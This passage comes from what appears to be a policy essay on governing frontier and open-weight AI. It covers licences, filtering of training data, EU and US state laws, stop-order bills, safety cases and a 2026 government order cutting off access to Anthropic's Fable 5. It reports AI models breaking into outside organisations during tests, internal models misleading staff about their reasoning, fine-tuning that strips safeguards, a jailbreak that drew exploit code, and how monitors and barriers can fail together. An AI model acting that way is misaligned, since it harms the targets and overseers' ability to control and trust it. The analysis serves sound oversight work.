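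Developers have their own reasons to avoid these cases. Many train their models on data from websites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them. Meta stopped sending takedown notices over its leaked LLaMA model, partly because recipients began to contest them.

The main reply is that a licence can work without a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues point out that large organisations have lawyers who check software terms before staff use it, and who would rather comply than test the law. Another possible reply is that European law protects some databases that lack copyright, though it is unsettled whether that protection covers weights. Henderson and Lemley themselves accept that courts might enforce some narrow terms against people who actually agreed to them. A licence won't stop the gang, but it might well stop the consultancy from selling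 Kestrel to an army.

They would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. A statute binds people who never saw the licence, and a public authority can enforce it when the developer has no interest in doing so. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. A statute also spares the public from rules that only a company wants, such as a blanket ban on medical use. But a licence can forbid some lies and insults that the US Constitution stops legislators from banning.

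California has tried combining licence terms with statutory duties. Its AI Transparency Act makes large providers of generative AI put hidden labels in the content their systems produce. When they license a system to other companies, the licence must require those companies to keep the system able to add the labels. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes that last duty, so the duty doesn't depend on anyone owning the weights.

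### Llama and the Chinese army

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama 2. In a paper published that June, they described fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version on about 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this or say whether the tool was in service.

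Llama's terms forbade military use, warfare and espionage. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. The licence allowed Meta to end users' permission, after which they had to delete the model. It also required users to accept the jurisdiction of California's courts.

Meta has not publicly sued anyone over ChatBIT, and it would probably have gained little by doing so. It would have had to prove that the army's researchers accepted the licence instead of getting a copy elsewhere, and that the use of a free model had caused it a loss. Even if Meta had won, a Californian court would probably have been unable to make a Chinese military academy delete its files. The licence did allow Meta to say clearly that it had not approved the work, which has some political value but does not prevent military use.

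A technical safeguard would probably have failed too. ChatBIT relied on Llama's ability to read and summarise text, which Meta could not have removed without ruining the model for everybody. It is also unclear how much the breach mattered. Meta dismissed the version of Llama involved as outdated, and Chinese developers had good open models of their own by then.

Three days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta could waive its own ban on military use. A Meta researcher who had been reassured by the ban had no say in the exception, and an outside user had no right to object.

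### Borrowing from patents

Biologists have imposed similar conditions with a firmer legal basis. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its patents on CRISPR gene editing to Monsanto for use in crops. The licence forbade gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, and sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. It also forbade work on tobacco products.

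Unlike a licence alone, a patent binds everyone in the country that grants it, including those who discover the same thing independently, so a rival of Monsanto's couldn't escape the conditions by working out the method itself. Seed companies are also easy to watch, because they sell their products openly and often need a regulator's approval.

But a patent usually lasts only 20 years from the application and has no force in countries where the owner didn't obtain one. It also does little to stop people who don't ask permission. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally, and patents played no part in the case.

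A patent is a poor fit for the Kestrel method. The applicant must explain the method well enough for a skilled person to use it, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Companies would then need a licence to use the method, but criminals could follow the published instructions without one. A patent could be reasonable for a method that is harmless to describe but expensive to use. Even then, it would normally belong to the researchers' employer, so the researchers would need the employer's agreement to set any conditions.

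In 2023 Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed in *Science* that AI developers give a trusted body the right to sue over licence violations, to make up for owners who don't enforce their rights. Developers would use a copyleft licence, which requires every derivative to carry the same terms, and include rules on ethical use. The idea comes partly from "patent trolls", companies that buy patents in order to sue people, but this body would act for the public. It could pursue users of thousands of models, including models whose makers have no lawyers or have gone out of business.

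An enforcer with many cases could develop consistent rules and treat people who report their own mistakes leniently. If its board included researchers, they would have a say in whether to sue, which they lack when their employer decides. But the enforcer would receive only the rights the developer had. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright in weights, it would often have no rights to enforce against people who never accepted the licence. A legislature could fix that by giving the enforcer a statutory right to sue, but that would be close to creating an ordinary regulator.

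### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned almost all the information it contains. The model learns to refuse dangerous questions, but the answers stay in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring them out again. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT.

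Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the safeguard survives them. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

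A team mostly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried keeping the dangerous material out of the model from the start. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models shared a 6.9-billion-parameter design but learned from different data.

The team filtered the data using a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The strictest version of the filter deleted every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. For the last stage of training, a milder version passed such documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones and roughly halved the deletions at that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

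The team then tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that never showed the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

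The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles taught the filtered models no dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company adapting a model for honest purposes might remove that safeguard by accident.

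O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. The researchers expect the training text to be the bigger obstacle. The collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. The filter therefore offers more protection against an amateur than against a government laboratory, which has its own experts and documents.

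The method has other limits:

- A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
- The models were small and weak by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make anything.
- Someone may find a better attack, so the results show only the least that an attacker could achieve.
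- Filtering doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abuse. In two other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

The team also tried teaching the filtered models false biology to deepen their ignorance. This had little benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps by teaching them to recognise the style of a right answer.

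Filtering training data is likely to work best for knowledge that is precise and rare. Kestrel's skill at finding security holes is neither, because it comes from understanding ordinary code. Deleting everything relevant would make the model bad at programming, and someone could still give it a hacking manual. The developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but that would do little to hinder a gang that collects them.

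A developer can also attack its own model before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. It had filtered some dangerous material from the training data, and its staff then fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" danger level. This is the right thing to test, since anyone can fine-tune the model once its weights are public, but the result doesn't cover techniques that people invent later.

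Events in 2026 give little reason to rely on safeguards against hacking. Z.ai spent two extra weeks working on GLM-5.3's safeguards, but the model still wrote working attacks on Firefox. The people who design a training filter have real influence over what strangers can do with a model, but only until the training run ends.

### European rules on open models

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, except those with high-risk or prohibited uses and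 those, such as chatbots, whose users must be told they are dealing with AI.

A developer can lose the exemption by putting conditions on use. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence isn't free and open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large companies to seek separate permission, as Llama's does. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. It would probably accept a ban on break-ins but might not accept a long list of moral rules, so the Act gives developers a reason to keep their behavioural clauses short.

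The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet all the duties whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. If training Kestrel took 6 × 10^25 operations, its developer would have to assess and reduce the risks of releasing it, including the risk that strangers would remove its safeguards. This is the Act's most useful provision on open weights, because it applies while the developer can still decide against release.

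Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The consultancy in Lyon would need more than 2 × 10^25 operations to take on any of Kestrel's duties, which would cost millions of dollars.

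The models in *Deep Ignorance* show that this threshold is poorly matched to the danger. For a given model, computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens. The team's longest attack used 305 million, or about 0.06% of the original training. The Act's rules don't cover models that small, but the proportion is what matters. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with hundreds of times less computing power than the threshold.

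A lower threshold would cover more of these people, but also every student who adapts a model for a thesis. A rule based on what the modification does would fit better. The Act already takes that approach when someone turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. That person counts as the provider of a high-risk system and must meet a provider's duties once the rules for those systems apply.

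The Commission can also order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Kestrel's developer could obey by deleting its own download page, asking other websites to delete theirs and warning known users. Reputable companies would probably stop using the model, but the gang would not. Unlike a car maker recalling a faulty car, the developer doesn't know everyone who has the model, and anyone who has it can make more copies. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A recall order can therefore reduce casual use, but it can't get the model back.

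### The debate over open weights

The first argument for open weights is their use in research. *Deep Ignorance* is an example, because testing whether a safeguard survives tampering requires the freedom to tamper with the model. The team published its models, with and without filtering, so that others could study how missing knowledge shows up inside a network. Researchers who have the weights also avoid the developer's filters and can't lose access to the model at short notice, as Codex users nearly did. A hospital with the weights can analyse patients' records without sending them to anyone.

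Open weights also limit the developer's power over others. Henderson and Lemley worry that a few companies could decide what information people see, and they value open models partly because users can alter them to give different answers. Outside researchers gain more control over the copies they hold, but the researchers who built the model have less, since neither they nor their employer can set new conditions when they learn something alarming.

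The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards, as it could if it only hosted the model. Suppose open release would bring benefits worth 10 in the first year and 40 afterwards, but there is a 5% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would do harm worth H. Releasing it now is worth 50 − 0.05H on average. If a year of hosted testing would certainly reveal the ability, and the developer would then never release the model, waiting is worth 0.95 × 40, or 38, on average. Waiting is therefore better if H is more than 240. If testing would catch the ability only half the time, H would have to exceed 440.

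The sum leaves out the benefits of hosted access during the year, which would strengthen the case for waiting, and the chance that someone else releases a similar model, which would weaken it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that critics should measure the marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and ordinary software. If criminals can already download a model as good as Kestrel, releasing Kestrel adds little to H and still brings most of the benefits.

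Marginal risk is the right measure for one release, but it can mislead when every developer uses it. Each can truthfully say that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published, yet these small increases can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release. The harm also depends on timing, because open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by some months, and defenders need that time to fix the security flaws found with the closed models.

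For most models these considerations favour release, because the possible harm is small and the benefits to research are large. For Kestrel they favour hosting it first, giving security teams access, and publishing the weights once the worst security holes are fixed or other open models have caught up. After that, keeping the weights secret would protect hardly anyone and would still prevent outside researchers from studying the model properly.

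## Rules that require developers to keep their systems under control

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and even a hosted model can do damage before the developer switches it off. Governments have therefore started to regulate how developers test and guard their models before release. American state laws mostly let each developer choose its own safety rules and then hold it to them. The EU's AI Act also lets a regulator decide whether a developer has done enough.

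### How the current laws work

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer uses test results to decide whether to release a model or rely on it heavily in-house. The developer must also publish a summary of its tests with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer with weak safeguards can therefore obey the law by describing them accurately and following them.

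New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach but gives developers less time to report incidents. The table compares the two laws with the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same size of model and of developer | Systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
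| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

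Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed almost unanimously in 2026, also applies to developers of large advanced models. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report, it borrows from the California and New York laws and adds an independent auditor to check whether the developer follows its own policies. The audit would expose a developer that ignored its policies, but the auditor's job doesn't include judging whether those policies are strong enough.

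Europe's penalties are much heavier than California's. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in enough to cover the maximum Californian fine in about 53 minutes, and the maximum European one in 11 days. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. But a developer might avoid many of these duties by keeping a model for its own use.

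### Who controls the thresholds

A framework usually starts with technical staff, who know what a test can detect and how much ability should count as dangerous. Once the law makes the framework binding, those staff have more influence over each release. If the researcher who tested Kestrel finds that it has crossed a threshold, her managers have to apply the safeguards, break the law or change the framework.

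SB 53 allows a developer to change its safety framework if it publishes a justification, which nobody outside the company has to approve. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework, and it slowed the release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI had a reasonable justification, because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But a company that simply wanted to keep a threshold from holding up a model could give the same justification.

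Legal liability may also lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. Suppose Kestrel's developer can promise either not to release a model that completes more than three of ten test break-ins, or to take "appropriate measures" if hacking ability becomes "significant". An auditor can check the first promise in an afternoon, but the second would carry far less legal risk for the company, and the state laws don't forbid it.

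These laws therefore strengthen the position of staff while the framework stays the same, but do not protect them when management revises it. One remedy would be to judge each model by the framework in force when its testing began, unless the new one is stricter. Another would be to publish any objections from the staff responsible for the thresholds alongside the company's justification. Managers could still overrule the staff, but the public would be able to see the objections.

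### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers lost control of models during tests meant to show whether the models were safe. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns for safety*. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had been running joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

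Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found break-ins at three unnamed organisations, the earliest in April. These details come from Anthropic's own account, although a company has little reason to invent such a thing about itself. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reported that Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

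California's reporting rule would probably not have required any of these disclosures. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and these break-ins apparently hurt nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes some behaviour during tests. New reporting deadlines wouldn't have helped much with Anthropic's breaches, because the company didn't know about them until it searched its records, so developers would also need a duty to look for incidents.

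The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is less well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The test results aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model behaved or how much the researchers' objections influenced the decision. It still looks like a case in which a developer withheld a model after its researchers warned it.

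On 24 November Axios reported wider alarm among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the companies' unreleased models were too powerful for the public, and some wanted all training of new models to stop. Others believed the problems could be fixed. The sources also said the most advanced internal systems sometimes gave misleading explanations of their reasoning.

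Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and Axios's method of finding them isn't known. Their claims about particular models remain unverified. Both companies replied on the record, and neither denied the claims. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and reports that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The article includes no response from executives to the charge that they would put profit before safety.

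### Proposals for a power to stop

Members of Congress have proposed powers to stop a dangerous model before it causes a catastrophe, because fines come after the harm and most of the duties in state laws concern paperwork.

In June 2026, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and would face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models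 for three years.

The sponsors then divided the draft into 11 bills and put the rules for the most powerful models in a separate one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

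1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from then to hold one and decide.
4. If the Secretary makes a full written finding, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time.

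An order would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who violated the order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A stop order would bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer violate it, so a member of Kestrel's training team could be prosecuted for continuing her work. But the order would also make it unusually safe for her to refuse, because California already protects employees who refuse to break the law, and she would not have to prove that her reading of the test results was right.

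Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own bill, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

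The podcast host Rob Wiblin gives the fullest account of the court procedure. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the Department's opinion. By his account, an order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
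|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | Secretary of Commerce | A judge, if the Secretary asks |
| When a judge is involved | After a final order | Before any order |
| How the judge decides | Upholds the order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful | Weighs the evidence afresh |
| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | 45 days |
| Renewal | New finding by the Secretary | New case in court |

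Amodei has asked for more than his company's draft provides. KTVU quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. A regulator could apply that test as soon as Kestrel passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, and would not have to show that a disaster was imminent. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said some ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language. thezvi quotes Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate, because a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept.

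None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The 11 bills had cleared the House Science Committee in the summer but had not reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was before another committee. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

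Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune worked on a separate bill, which Semafor reported in September was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. It stalled, in part because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to unnamed sources cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*.

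### Objections to stop orders

Critics of both bills say officials could act only when it was nearly too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to have the power to make companies close safety gaps earlier. Wiblin finds it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would qualify under Anthropic's draft, which requires a "present or impending" risk.

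The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase, but its wording allows a broader reading. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass death or damage. The risk, rather than the disaster, must be present or impending, so a model that already posed a real chance of disaster might qualify even if the disaster was months away. A judge who deferred to the Secretary could accept that reading. It would be harder to defend under Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to explain when the harm would occur.

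The imminence test is more serious because states would lose powers. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks Anthropic's bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. The draft would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. It also contains a clause about state orders that suspend a model, but Wiblin notes that this clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so states might accidentally keep the power to suspend models. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. Transformer reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would displace state laws before its own rules were in place, and developers would have a year to publish their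 federal frameworks.

Others fear that an administration would use a stop order to punish a company it disliked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He says the draft's limits make more sense to anyone who distrusts the executive branch. Anthropic has reason for distrust, because government orders forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

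The FRONTIER Act does little to address this fear during the first 45 days. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a developer might lose six weeks of work and never get to argue in court that the order was unjustified. The Secretary could not reissue the order on the same facts, which limits the abuse but doesn't compensate the developer.

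Requiring a judge seems right, and it needn't be slow, because courts can issue temporary orders within a day or two. The burden of proof in Anthropic's draft is the greater obstacle. A better rule would let a judge grant a short order on reasonable evidence of serious danger, but require fuller proof for a longer one. If state attorneys general could also go to the court, as Wiblin suggests, one reluctant Secretary could not block every case.

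The complaint that such laws favour large companies is weaker, at least on auditing costs. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A $2 million audit would be 0.2% of that minimum. The most expensive duty, continuous review by a licensed verifier, would apply only to developers with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue.

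Stop orders may be a bigger problem for developers of open-weight models. Nobody can recall released weights, so a cautious official would have to block an open release of a model that she might have allowed on a hosted service. In remarks quoted by Transformer, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers in July of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Because an order would also cover later models trained on a banned model's outputs, a small company could lose its product because of a much larger company's mistake. The Act would let an official limit this by exempting derived models that lack the dangerous ability.

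### What a law cannot supply

A legislature can order a developer to contain its models and punish it for failing, but that doesn't give the developer a way to do it. Fire codes work because engineers know how to build a fire door. Researchers have no comparably reliable method for containing models that can mislead the people and software watching them. If Axios's sources are right, developers are already struggling with some of their unreleased models. Without a reliable method, stopping work on a model is the only sure way to comply, which is why the power to block matters so much.

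Testing alone can't show that a system is under control, because dangerous behaviour may be rare. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations in 141,000 runs. If each break-in happened in a single run, someone who checked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. If testers see no failures in 1,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a million runs a day, that rate would allow up to about 3,000 failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

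The other approach is to require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms submit safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A regulator has to accept the operator's safety case before the platform can run. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a stop order puts it on the government.

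In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might try, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but would not try.
- Deference: other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

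Kestrel is good at hacking, so its developer can't use the first argument for hacking and would probably rely on control. Suppose Kestrel attempts a break-in on one task in 10,000, a monitor misses one attempt in 100, and the network's barriers fail against one in 100. If these failures are independent, one task in 100 million ends in a break-in. At a million tasks a day, that is one break-in every 100 days on average.

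The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor and the barriers fail independently. A model capable enough to get past the monitor may also get past the barriers. If the barriers fail half the time when the monitor does, a break-in happens every two days. The developer's evidence should therefore include tests in which people try hard to defeat both defences together.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $1 trillion could pass despite a 10% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, because the expected loss would be only $500 billion. The people harmed might not be the ones who benefited. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice have to tell the Commission why they consider the remaining risk acceptable,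 and what would undermine that conclusion. This explanation is close to a safety case, although the Commission does not have to approve it before the model goes on sale.

### Evaluators inside the company

A regulator that reads a safety case also needs someone to check it. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that it need not pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. An outsider can't tell from reading the report whether engineers follow those safeguards when they're busy.

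Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with access like an employee's. They can read test logs, interview staff and repeat experiments. They can also notice when a team stops running a test because the results are inconvenient. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an early example, though Anthropic chose the evaluator and still withholds some technical information from it.

The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to records, systems and personnel. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed its framework, and would report at least every six months. The government and the developer would receive the report at the same time, so the developer couldn't remove unfavourable findings. If the verifier found an imminent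 catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, so the Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or approved models that proved dangerous. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to register but not to hold a licence. Bullock, quoted by thezvi, predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. But he credits the draft with employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information.

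An employee who discusses a danger with METR currently has little legal protection, even if METR understands the problem better than any official does. If the law gave the verifier a right to question personnel, researchers would have someone to talk to, and the developer could no longer treat every such conversation as a possible leak. The rule should also let staff approach the verifier without an invitation, since the verifier can't ask about a danger it doesn't know about.

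A model's access to its developer's systems matters most before release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an unreleased system heavily for programming, agent work and producing data, and had no plans to offer it to customers. A law that applied only to products would not cover such a model, even though it may have wide access to the company's code and computers, and a fault can spread before any customer sees it.

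SB 53 only lightly regulates developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. In that time, a developer can train a model, run thousands of copies of it and replace it. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build others would give an embedded evaluator time to object, provided someone had the power to extend the wait.

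## When the government decides who may use a model

Congress has not given any official a specific power to stop a dangerous model. In June 2026 the US government stopped one anyway, using a law meant to keep American technology from foreign rivals.

### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round the model's filters. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

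At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

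Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that he thinks officials' real goal was to block Americans too (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*).

Suppose two of the six researchers behind Kestrel are in the United States on work visas. If their employer received the same letter, those two could no longer use the model they had helped build, while colleagues who are US citizens or green card holders could. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such an order might shut out some of the people who could repair the fault.

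The two sides disagreed about how serious the fault was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw Fable. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, known flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

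Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Her opinion may not be wholly independent, because Anthropic had asked an outside expert to assess the findings and Axios's description of that expert fits her. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, though most had not read Amazon's report.

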